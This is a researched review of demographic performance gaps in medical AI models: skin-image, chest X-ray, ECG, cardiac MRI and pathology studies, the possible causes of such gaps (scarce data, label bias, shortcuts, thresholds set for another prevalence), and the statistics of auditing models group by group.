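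Researchers are starting to collect images where dark-skinned patients live. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) cites two image sets, PASSION from sub-Saharan Africa and DermaCon-IN, which covers skin disorders in India. King's Health Partners (2026) describes SkincAIr, a project to build a phone app that helps front-line health workers in sub-Saharan Africa diagnose neglected tropical skin diseases. For a model trained on European or American photographs, the range of skin tones would be new and the diseases would be rare in its training data, so its total gap there could be much larger than its gap on DDI.

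### Chest X-rays that wrongly appear healthy

The best-known evidence of a gap in X-rays comes from Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained separate networks on three public American collections, MIMIC-CXR (371,858 images from a Boston hospital), CheXpert (223,648 from Stanford) and ChestX-ray14 (112,120 from the National Institutes of Health), and another network on all three combined. No patient appeared in both the training and the test data.

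For each image, the network scores each disease on a list and also scores "no finding", which means none of the diseases is present. The researchers turned the "no finding" score into a yes or no using one threshold for all patients in a collection. They then measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of ill patients whom the network labelled "no finding". If a hospital used such a network to decide who sees a doctor first, these patients would go to the back of the queue.

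The networks were about as accurate as the best of their time, with average AUCs between 0.81 and 0.86. In MIMIC-CXR, however, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and people with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women.

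The study has no race or insurance data for CheXpert, but the rate was also higher for women there, and the age group with the highest rate was 20 to 40. The NIH collection was an exception, with the highest rates among men and people over 80. The NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses that its researchers are studying, and the test set contains few people over 80, so these results may not be a good guide to ordinary hospitals.

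Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also found that the groups with more missed illness generally had fewer false alarms. The networks tended to label these patients healthy. If the networks had simply been worse at reading these groups' X-rays, both kinds of error should have been more common.

### Is the model biased, or do the groups differ?

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, object that differences between the groups could produce the same pattern. In CheXpert, 7 percent of White women over 40 have the "no finding" label, compared with 21 percent of Black women under 40. They argue that we should expect a single threshold to perform differently in groups that differ this much.

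Bayes' rule shows how this can happen if the network can estimate a patient's age or race from the X-ray, as many can. Suppose an ambiguous image is five times as likely to come from a healthy person as from an ill one. The odds that the patient is healthy are then

5 × (share of the group that is healthy) / (share that is ill)

For the older White women, the odds of being healthy are 5 × 7/93 = 0.38, a probability of 27 percent. For the younger Black women, they are 5 × 21/79 = 1.33, a probability of 57 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, the network flags the older patient as ill and the younger one as healthy, although their images contain equally strong evidence of disease. Across many patients, it will miss more illness and raise fewer false alarms in the younger group.

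Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this pattern. Their check on the two kinds of error therefore rules out simple noise, but it can't distinguish a biased network from a well-calibrated one with a shared threshold.

Another result from Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues fits this explanation. Among patients the network labelled healthy, the share who were actually ill was lower for women than for men and lower for younger patients than for older ones. Although the network was more likely to miss illness in a young person who had it, its "healthy" label was more reliable for young people than for old people. The researchers attribute this reversal to differences in disease prevalence.

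The labels can also be wrong. Software extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and when researchers compared some of CheXpert's labels with radiologists' own annotations, the software's F1 for "no finding" was as low as 0.76. Doctors may also have overlooked disease more often in some groups, and the labels would then repeat their mistakes. Since the training and test images came from the same random split, the test labels would contain these mistakes too. A network that copied the doctors' errors could then look fairer than one that found the overlooked disease.

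This makes the size of the gap hard to trust, but it doesn't easily explain the gap's direction. If a network found disease that doctors had missed, it would appear to raise more false alarms in the underserved groups, but those groups had fewer. Prevalence is the better explanation of the two. It is also easier to correct, for example by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds, whereas Bernhardt and colleagues think mislabelled images probably need new labels.

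Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raised a further objection in the same journal, in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues answered both letters in a single reply that year. In their original paper, they had already accepted that the labels may contain doctors' biases and written that the disparities "probably originate from the data". They had also argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when prevalence differs, because a missed illness delays treatment whatever the statistical reason for it.

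Bernhardt and colleagues don't suggest that the networks are fair, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues don't deny that prevalence differs, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. The 2021 results are good evidence that these networks, used with the same threshold for every group, would miss more ill patients in some groups, but weak evidence that the networks had learned to read those patients' X-rays less well.

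### Newer X-ray models compared with radiologists

A later study, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), avoids some of the trouble with labels. It tested CheXzero, a model trained to match X-rays from MIMIC-CXR with the text of their reports. To diagnose pneumonia, CheXzero measures whether the image more closely matches a sentence saying that the patient has pneumonia or one saying that the patient does not.

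On 666 CheXpert images with labels from radiologists, CheXzero had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for three conditions. It was about as accurate as three other radiologists who read the same images, and in some cases more accurate. But its rates of missed illness differed more between groups than the radiologists' did, whether Yang and colleagues divided patients by sex, age or race. If some groups' X-rays were harder to read, the radiologists should have had similar gaps, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

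The comparison by race is much less certain than it looks. About 5 percent of the images in CheXpert come from Black patients, so a test set of 666 images with the same mix would contain about 36, and only those with the condition count towards the rate of missed illness. Yang and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which are hard to obtain from a test set of this size. They probably come from comparing a thousand resampled copies of the same data, and p-values calculated that way shrink as the number of copies grows.

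The argument about thresholds also applies to Yang and colleagues' results, because CheXzero used one threshold for everyone and they found significant differences in prevalence between the groups in MIMIC-CXR.

Larger collections give a better estimate of the gaps. In MIMIC-CXR, the share of ill patients labelled "no finding" was about 20 percentage points higher among women aged 18 to 40 than among women over 80. In PadChest, a Spanish collection, Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings in 39,053 images that doctors had labelled by hand. The rate of missed cases differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between the youngest adults and the over-80s for 45 findings.

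The largest gaps deserve less weight because they come from findings that appeared in few images. The largest gap between the sexes was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, but only 102 images showed that finding. For tracheostomy tubes, the gap between age groups was 100 points, meaning the model missed every tube in one group and none in the other. Only 163 images across all ages showed a tube, so one of those two groups probably contained only a handful.

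Training models on reports instead of disease labels did not consistently narrow the gaps. CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional network on MIMIC-CXR, where the two were about equally accurate overall. On the other four collections, the conventional network generally had smaller gaps. Ben Glocker, one of the critics of the 2021 study, has since found race and sex bias in another general-purpose X-ray model, according to the Radiological Society of North America.

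The worst failures may occur in groups that are not defined by age, sex or race. In October 2026, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* reported on a model that detects an enlarged heart, using 223,228 chest X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 80 to 94 percent across groups defined by recorded information. It ranged from 61 to 90 percent when an algorithm grouped the X-rays by visual similarity, as measured by a neural network.

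Some of that wider range is expected, because an algorithm that forms its own groups can isolate unusual images. Accuracy also depends on prevalence, which probably differed between the groups. But the researchers could often explain the groups afterwards by the type of patient or how the hospital took the X-ray, so the low scores are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

### Heart tracings that transferred well

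An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A model can use it to estimate whether a patient has a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out too little of its blood with each beat. Doctors usually measure ejection fraction with ultrasound, so an accurate ECG model could help them decide whom to scan.

In *Assessing and Mitigating Bias in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Noseworthy and colleagues (2020) studied almost 100,000 patients to test whether a model that detects a low ejection fraction (35 percent or less) from heart tracings would fail outside the homogeneous, mostly White population it was trained on. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence and ECG*, the AUC remained high for White, Asian, Black, Hispanic and Native American patients.

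A test in the opposite direction gave a similar result. In *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography to predict regurgitant valvular heart diseases*, models trained on patients in East Asia to detect leaking heart valves were highly accurate in an American population, with no difference in performance between ethnic groups.

ECGs differ on average between ethnic groups, so these models faced a shift in their inputs. They plausibly succeeded because a weak or leaking heart changes the electrical signal in much the same way in everyone. That would make the shift a covariate shift, and a model flexible enough to handle the range of inputs would lose little performance. The fall detectors for people with amputations probably transferred well for a similar reason.

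Comparing whole racial groups can hide worse performance in a subgroup. The valve study notes that Kaur and colleagues found no significant overall differences between racial groups, but *Artificial Intelligence and ECG* describes a heart failure prediction model with a lower AUC in young Black women than in other groups.

Models that read heart scans have not transferred across groups as well as models that read heart tracings. *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging* examined software that outlines the heart's chambers, using MRI scans from 5,903 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large health study. The volunteers were 81 percent White and 52 percent male. The paper used the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the software's outline and an expert's on a scale from 0 to 1.

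The researchers found a clear gap by race but only small differences by sex. The racial gap remained after they adjusted for heart-disease risk factors and other possible confounders. They think racial imbalance in the training data caused it. The small differences by sex fit this explanation, because the data included nearly equal numbers of men and women. Unmeasured differences in body shape or scan quality could still contribute.

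An error in the outline can change a diagnosis, because doctors calculate the ejection fraction from the outlined volumes. The review *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites a study of an MRI model trained on data from a group that was more than 80 percent White. The model misclassified heart failure more than six times as often in Chinese patients as in White patients. The ratio alone doesn't show how many patients were affected, since a sixfold difference could mean error rates of 3 and 0.5 percent or 30 and 5 percent.

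The contrast between tracings and scans may come partly from how performance was measured. A consistent shift in a model's output for one group doesn't change the AUC for that group, but it does affect Dice scores and error rates at a fixed diagnostic cut-off. An ECG study that reported missed cases at the cut-off a hospital would use might find a gap that AUC does not show.

### Pathology slides

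Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining stained slices of tissue under a microscope, and models can now read digital images of these slides. A team led by a researcher named Yu tested four standard pathology models on slides from 20 types of cancer. A patient's race or age is not obvious from a slide, but Healthcare in Europe reports that all four models were less accurate for some groups defined by self-reported race, gender or age.

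Part of such a gap could come from differences between hospitals. Each hospital prepares and scans its slides a little differently, and a model can learn these differences along with the disease. The developers of a test called PathoROB examined 20 widely used pathology models and found weaknesses of this kind in all of them, according to analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue*. Larger models trained on more diverse data did best.

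In the tumour-detection task from *WILDS*, accuracy dropped sharply at a new hospital. If a hospital treats mostly Black patients and supplies few training slides, a model that is sensitive to the hospital's staining will be less accurate for Black patients, even if their tumours look the same as other patients'. A fair comparison of racial groups would therefore need patients from the same hospitals.

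### Why there are almost no figures for disabled patients

Nobody can calculate a gap for disabled patients unless the data record who is disabled. The five X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used include sex and age, and two also include race, but disability is not among the listed patient characteristics. DDI records skin tone. Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez (2025) note in their tutorial for researchers, *Bias and Fairness in Medical Imaging*, that most studies of bias cover sex or gender, race or ethnicity, and sometimes age, and that other characteristics receive much less attention.

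There are good reasons to expect gaps. A curved spine changes the shape of the chest and the position of the heart on an X-ray. Someone who can't stand may have the X-ray taken while sitting or lying down, which makes the heart look larger. Metal rods and implanted devices can hide the tissue behind them. A model trained on few such images might mistake these features for disease or miss disease beside them.

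Researchers could sometimes recover the missing information from hospital records. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues obtained race and insurance data for MIMIC-CXR by linking the X-rays to a separate database of such records. Diagnosis codes in the records could also identify many people with a spinal cord injury or cerebral palsy. These codes would be less useful for disabilities that a hospital has no reason to record, and they don't show whether the person could stand for the X-ray.

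Buyers of commercial software may have little information about how it performs for different groups, even for more commonly recorded characteristics. In June 2026, Osaka Metropolitan University announced a review of how commercial radiology products report performance by demographic group. The review's lead author, Shannon Walston, described a "systemic problem" and called for more thorough reporting and validation.

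The table gives the main results by field. The studies used different measures, so a larger number in one row does not necessarily mean a larger gap.

| Field | Study and date | Groups | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disease | Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022 | Light and dark skin | Recognition of malignant lesions | Worse on dark skin; gap closed after fine-tuning |
| Skin disease | *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, 2026 | Skin tones, in pooled analyses | AUC | A few points |
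| Chest X-ray | Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, 2021 | Sex, age, race, insurance | Ill patients labelled healthy | Higher for women, young, Black, Hispanic and Medicaid patients in MIMIC-CXR |
| Chest X-ray | Yang and colleagues, 2025 | Women aged 18–40 and over 80 | Ill patients labelled healthy | About 20 points |
| Chest X-ray | Yang and colleagues, 2025 | Women and men | Missed cases of 48 findings | Over 5 points for 31 findings |
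| Chest X-ray | *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, 2026 | Recorded groups | Accuracy | 14 points between best and worst |
| Chest X-ray | *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, 2026 | Groups found by an algorithm | Accuracy | 29 points between best and worst |
| Heart tracing | Noseworthy and colleagues, 2020 | Five racial and ethnic groups | AUC | High in every group |
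| Heart MRI | *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, 2022 | Race and sex | Dice score | Clear gap by race, little by sex |
| Pathology | Healthcare in Europe, 2025 | Race, gender, age | Diagnostic accuracy | Lower for some groups in all four models |

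## Is missing data the cause of the gap?

Missing data causes some performance gaps but not others. In a well-known experiment, chest X-ray models trained only on images from one sex were less accurate for the other. But a gap can remain even when the training data is balanced, and more data of the same kind could not have stopped one widely used risk score from underestimating how sick Black patients were.

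### Seven possible causes

When the training data includes only a few people from a group, the model learns their peculiarities along with what the group has in common. Accuracy for the group should then keep rising as developers add data from more of its members.

A model can also receive inputs outside the range of its training data, such as the short, weak steps of someone who shuffles. Errors should cluster among the people least like those it was trained on, as they did among the stroke survivors who walked slowest. The missing examples don't always have to come from the target group. For prosthetic hands, recordings from 40 able-bodied people were a better starting point than recordings from ten amputees.

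To detect concept shift, researchers can match people from the two groups who have similar inputs and check whether their outcomes differ.

If a sensor produces a noisier signal in one group, a model will be less accurate for that group even if it was trained on plenty of the group's data. Noise that is equal for everyone can also affect groups differently. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that noisy inputs pull predictions towards the overall average, which produces larger errors for a group that is far from average. This may be one reason some algorithms overestimate the speed of slow walkers.

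Labels can be wrong more often in one group than in another, and the test labels usually contain the same mistakes. An independent measure, such as a biopsy or a blood test, can reveal them.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no medical connection to it, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. If the shortcut works more often for one group, the model will seem more accurate for that group. This gap should shrink or disappear when researchers compare only patients who have the feature, or only patients who lack it.

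Finally, a shared decision threshold may suit the prevalence in one group but not another. In the Spanish X-ray collection PadChest, 21.8 percent of men's images and 6.8 percent of women's show signs of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), according to *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026). A model that learns this difference will tend to miss COPD more often in women than in men, for the reason critics of the 2021 underdiagnosis study gave.

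### Why doubling the data can close one gap and not another

A hypothetical tracker serves people with partial spinal cord injuries, who sometimes walk and sometimes use a wheelchair. For each task, its developers have 2,000 windows of data from able-bodied people and 1,000 from injured people.

Suppose the error in recognising stair climbing is 5 + 10,000/n percent, where n is the number of windows from the user's group. The 5 percent would remain even with unlimited data, and the rest comes from having too few examples. With 2,000 windows from able-bodied people and 1,000 from injured people, the error is 10 percent for able-bodied people and 15 percent for injured people. Doubling the injured group's data lowers its error to 10 percent and closes the gap.

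The tracker must also distinguish moving from sitting. In 30 percent of the injured group's windows, the waist sensor records the same faint signal whether the person is sitting or rolling smoothly forward. The two are equally likely in these windows, so any model will misclassify half of them. Even if it classifies every other window correctly, its error rate will be 15 percent, however much data it is trained on.

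| Task | Able-bodied people | Injured people, 1,000 windows | Injured people, 2,000 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising stairs | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Telling moving from sitting | 2% | 15% | 15% |

The error for injured people starts at 15 percent in both tasks, so the developers could not tell from that figure which gap more data would close. They would have to train on different amounts of data and see whether the error falls for each task.

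*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) proves a general version of this point. If even the best possible model would have a higher error rate in one group than in another, equalising the rates requires either extra information or a model that performs worse than the best one for at least one group. In the wheelchair example, a motion sensor on the wheel would supply the extra information.

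### Changing the share of women in X-ray data

The strongest evidence that representation matters comes from Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained networks to detect 14 diseases in the NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection, using training sets in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the images came from women. They kept the amount of data fixed and matched the number of images of each disease between the sexes, so neither a shortage of data nor a difference in prevalence could explain the results. They measured AUC separately for men and women.

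They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data, each with 48,568 images. Networks trained only on men's images had a consistently lower AUC for women than networks trained only on women's images, and the reverse was true for men. This difference is a direct measure of the transfer gap. The pattern was the same with three network designs and in a second dataset, CheXpert, with 27,147 images in each split.

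Even when a sex supplied 25 percent of the images, its AUC averaged across all diseases was significantly lower than with a balanced set. But models trained on a balanced set performed about as well for each sex as models trained only on that sex, which suggests that a group needs enough examples but not necessarily a majority. The number needed seems to vary by task, since the pulse-sensor experiments showed no consistent penalty even when women supplied only 20 percent of recordings.

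The 20 splits reused many of the same images, so they are not independent experiments, and the significance tests probably overstate the certainty of the result. Agreement between two collections from different hospitals is better evidence.

### Gaps that remain after balancing

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, revisited the experiment with the same two collections. Some patients had far more images than others, up to 184 in the NIH collection, so the researchers used only one image per patient. For each disease, they trained separate networks on sets that were 0, 50 or 100 percent female and tested them on equal numbers of men and women.

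Imbalance does not appear to be the only cause of the gap. For most combinations of disease and collection, the sex that supplied the training data did not always score higher. In the NIH collection, networks detected pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) better in men even when every training image came from a woman. In CheXpert, they detected it better in women whatever the mix of men and women in the training data.

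Anatomy cannot easily explain a gap that reverses between hospitals. One anatomical explanation was that breast tissue casts a shadow over the lower lungs. Ferrante and Echeveste note that this also makes X-rays harder for radiologists to read. Weng and colleagues tested the explanation by cropping out the lower two-fifths of every image. Accuracy fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained.

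They also trained pneumothorax networks on one collection and tested them on the other. *Machine learning for medical imaging*, a review of common research errors, describes such tests as a way to reveal bias in a data set. Large gaps between the sexes appeared only when the test images came from the NIH, whichever collection supplied the training images. This suggests that something about the NIH's images or labels contributes to the gaps.

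Wrong labels may be one cause of the gap. When a patient had several images, Weng and colleagues chose one labelled with the disease if they could. Accuracy was much higher than when they chose at random, especially in the NIH collection. They take this as evidence that software had labelled many images of ill patients "no finding", perhaps because it misread reports that stated only that nothing had changed since the previous X-ray. Their choice may also have made the task easier by leaving out images taken when a patient's disease had partly cleared.

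Weng and colleagues also found that the sex ratio of the training data affected accuracy, strongly for some diseases, so their results do not contradict those of Larrazabal and colleagues. Adding women's images can make a model more accurate for women without making it equally accurate for both sexes, because the total gap also includes a difficulty gap.

A shortcut may also contribute to the pneumothorax gap. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube visible on later X-rays. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that networks were more likely to miss a pneumothorax when there was no drain and to report a false pneumothorax when there was one. Such a network would detect more cases in whichever sex had drains more often.

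Suppose a network detects 90 percent of cases with a drain and 50 percent of those without. If 60 percent of men's cases and 40 percent of women's have drains, it will detect 74 percent of cases in men and 66 percent in women, even though it handles similar images the same way. Adding more women's images with the same share of drains would preserve the 8-point gap. The network would also still do worst on untreated patients of either sex, which is the more serious problem.

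Thresholds may matter even more. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested up to 117 chest X-ray models on each of five collections. In four of the collections, no model had a significant difference in AUC between women and men, and in one of those four, MIMIC-CXR, no model had a significant racial difference either. In the fifth, PadChest, 8 of 54 models had a significant sex difference, and seven of these detected an enlarged heart more accurately in women. But with one threshold for everyone, false-alarm rates differed significantly between the sexes for 93 of 117 models in MIMIC-CXR and 46 of 54 in PadChest.

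These tests could have missed modest gaps, because in one of the main analyses the average AUC difference between the sexes typically had to reach about 0.035 to count as significant. This may partly explain why they showed no gap in the NIH collection, where Weng and colleagues found a large one for pneumothorax. The contrast between AUC and false alarms is still informative, because more training data would not normally correct a badly placed threshold.

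Models do not always perform best for the largest group in the data. *FairLLaVA* (2026) compared models that describe chest X-rays in words. On MIMIC-CXR, the models almost always scored highest for Black patients, although White patients supplied more than twice as much of the data. On PadChest, people over 65 were by far the largest age group, but the models never scored highest for them.

### A risk score trained on cost instead of illness

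Wrong labels can create a gap even when a group is well represented. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial risk score that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The study used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was above the 97th percentile.

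At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, so the difference was not just in how doctors recorded diagnoses.

The score did not use race as an input. It predicted the cost of a patient's care in the following year about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, actual costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because the score predicted cost accurately, it underestimated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients.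 More data with the same label would have made the cost prediction more accurate but would not have removed this bias.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained new models on the same hospital's patients, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up.

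The paper's better-known result, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which aren't available when a model makes its predictions, so 26.7 percent is a better estimate of what changing the label would achieve. Even the new label is imperfect, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses.

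Doctors corrected little of the bias. They made many of the enrolment decisions after seeing the score, and 19.2 percent of the patients who joined the programme were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores.

### Models can detect race, but do they use it?

The cost score had no direct information about race, but X-rays contain information about race that models can detect and radiologists cannot. In *Reading Race* (2021; journal version Gichoya et al., 2022), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from medical images. On chest X-rays, the AUC for identifying Black patients was between 0.95 and 0.99, and it was still at least 0.96 on images from a different hospital.

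The researchers could not find out how the networks predicted race. A model given only body mass index had an AUC of 0.55, and one given only the patients' disease labels reached at most 0.61. Removing information about bone density or blanking out any one-ninth of the image hardly affected the networks' performance. Tissue slides contain a weaker signal of race. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), models predicted race from them with an AUC of 0.662.

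A network trained to detect disease also retains information about race. Banerjee and colleagues froze every layer of such a network except the last, so the features it computed from each image could not change. They then replaced the last layer with one trained to predict race from those features, which gave an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. They conclude that disease models are likely to use racial cues in their decisions.

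The test doesn't establish that conclusion. A disease score is a weighted combination of features. Suppose one feature reflects fluid in the lungs and another reflects race. If the disease layer gives the race feature a weight of zero, that feature has no effect on the disease score, but a new layer can still give it a large weight and use it to predict race. The AUC of 0.86 therefore shows that the features contain information about race, but not that the original network used it.

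A useful control would be to run the same test on a network that was never trained to detect disease. If its features predicted race equally well, disease training could not be the reason they contain that information. A more direct test would be to alter the racial information in an image while leaving the disease unchanged, and check whether the disease score changes. This is difficult when nobody knows which parts to alter. Researchers can more easily compare the scores of patients of different races who have the same disease severity and age, although unmeasured differences could remain.

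Even if a network uses group information, more evidence is needed to show that this harms anyone, because whether it does depends on why the group and the label are related.

### Drawing the causes of a biased data set

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, use causal diagrams to separate the possible reasons. In these diagrams, an arrow from one thing to another means that the first influences the second. Disease affects both the image and the label, and a patient's group may add one of three arrows:

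- group → disease: the disease is more common in one group (a prevalence disparity)
- group → appearance: the same disease looks different in the image (a presentation disparity)
- group → label: similar patients get different diagnoses or annotations (an annotation disparity)

Group information can help a model that already uses the signs of disease to predict the label, but only if at least one of these arrows is present. In that case, ordinary training rewards the model for using it.

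Whether a model should use the relationship between a patient's group and a disease depends on whether that relationship will hold where hospitals use the model. Alzheimer's disease really is more common in older people, so a model that reads brain scans should take age into account. But suppose unequal access to dermatologists makes skin cancer look more common in one racial group than it is. A model that learned this pattern would estimate risk incorrectly in a clinic with equal access.

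The two situations can produce identical data but need opposite treatment. Rebalancing the data or stopping the model from using group information could help with the skin lesions, whereas hiding age would make the Alzheimer's model worse. No algorithm can determine the right remedy from the data alone, so someone has to know how the hospital recruited, scanned and diagnosed its patients.

The other disparities are harder to repair. If one region refers patients for ultrasound later than another, the disease will look more advanced in that region's scans. Jones and colleagues think better data may be the only general solution to this problem. If software labels English reports more accurately than Spanish ones, the remedy is probably to relabel the images consistently. Standard fairness measures are also unreliable in this case, because they compare the model's answers with the faulty labels.

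Real data sets often have several of these problems at once. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested a skin-disease model trained on 12,024 American cases. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points for other American patients and 12.86 points for patients in Colombia.

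To find out what had changed, the researchers drew a causal diagram and tested each part of it. For example, they weighted the American and Colombian patients to have the same mix of ages and sexes, and found that three of the 27 categories of skin condition were still more common in one country than the other. The Colombian patients were also older, and the images differed even after adjustment for age, sex and condition. A remedy designed for only one kind of shift might therefore not work.

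In Schrouff and colleagues' second experiment, a correction that reduced the gap in general intensive care increased it in cardiac units. A model that predicted long stays in general intensive care had a gap of about 7 points between age groups. They adjusted its outputs to equalise the error rates, which reduced the gap to 0.8 points. In cardiac units, the gap was 11.4 points with the adjustment and about 7 without it. One likely reason is that the original model was less accurate for people aged 45 to 64 in general units but more accurate for them in cardiac units, so a correction based on the general units favoured the wrong group.

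The table lists each cause with the evidence for it and a possible remedy. Developers may need more than one remedy when several causes are present.

| Cause | Telltale evidence | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Accuracy for the group keeps rising as its data grow | Data from more members of the group |
| Inputs outside the training range | Errors cluster among people least like the source group | Data that cover the missing range |
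| Concept shift | People with similar inputs have different outcomes in different groups | Labelled data from the target group, or an input that explains the difference |
| Noisier signal | Accuracy stays low even with plenty of the group's own data | A better sensor or an extra measurement |
| Wrong or biased labels | Labels disagree with an independent measure more often in one group | New labels, or a different outcome to predict |
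| Shortcut | The gap shrinks when groups are balanced for the feature | Training data in which the feature no longer predicts the answer |
| Threshold set for another prevalence | AUC is similar, but rates of missed cases and false alarms differ | Probability calibration and a threshold suited to the target group |

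## How can a gap be found before and after a model is released?

Before releasing a model, developers can find a gap by testing it on enough people from each group, using cases with known answers. Few published tests of commercial products do this. After release, the correct answers often arrive late or never. Automatic monitors can work without them, and some need only a few hundred images to detect that the patients or equipment have changed. But they cannot reliably show whether the model has become less accurate.

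### Auditing a model group by group

A subgroup audit compares a model's errors between groups of people. The auditor should name the groups beforehand, because anyone who checks enough groups will by chance find some that seem badly served.

The measure used to compare groups should reflect the harm that a model's errors cause. For a hospital's readmission score, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, an audit procedure for clinical risk models, would compare the rate of missed cases, because a high-risk patient who is missed goes home without extra support, whereas a false alarm mostly wastes staff time. For sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, they would compare missed cases at a fixed rate of alarms, because staff start to ignore alarms that are too frequent.

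The auditor then calculates the measure for each group, with an interval showing its uncertainty. For a sensitivity p measured on n true cases, the 95 percent interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 50 true cases and a sensitivity of 0.80, this gives 0.80 ± 0.11. Only people who have the condition count towards n, so if one in ten people in the group has it, the auditor needs about 500 people from that group to get 50 cases.

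Finally, the auditor has to correct for the number of comparisons. Fifteen groups and four measures make 60 tests. If the model served everyone equally well, 60 independent tests at the usual 5 percent level would still have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one false finding. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. Roy and colleagues use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the gaps reported. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/m, the second with 0.05 × 2/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. The auditor then reports every gap up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.20 and 0.60, the auditor would report three gaps under Benjamini–Hochberg and one under Bonferroni.

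### How many people an audit needs

Comparing two groups takes more people than measuring one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities p and q, the number of true cases needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

To detect a difference between sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.80, an audit needs 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 true cases per group. If one person in ten has the condition, that means about 2,000 people from each group. With a Bonferroni correction for 60 tests, the number of cases needed rises to about 440 per group.

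Many groups are too small to test reliably for a gap. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared two kinds of model across 156 clinical subgroups, only 57 of which were large enough for an adequately powered comparison. The subgroup with the largest estimated difference also had substantial uncertainty.

In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) made a similar calculation for software that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays. To measure a sensitivity of 90 percent to within 5 percentage points for each sex, a study needs 139 male and 139 female patients with tuberculosis. One study of 1,232 patients had only 139 with tuberculosis, counting both sexes. By this standard, 14 of 21 tuberculosis data sets may be too small to compare the sexes. Even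 the data sets that are large enough may not reveal a modest gap, because when the sensitivity for each sex is accurate to within 5 points, the difference between them is accurate only to within about 7.

An overall figure offers little protection. Walston and colleagues calculate how low one group's sensitivity could be if the model never missed a case in anyone else:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / (group's share of the cases)

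If a model's overall sensitivity is 84 percent, its sensitivity could be as low as 66 percent for a group that makes up 47 percent of the cases, and zero for a group that makes up 14 percent. These are worst cases, not estimates, but readers can't rule them out from a published average.

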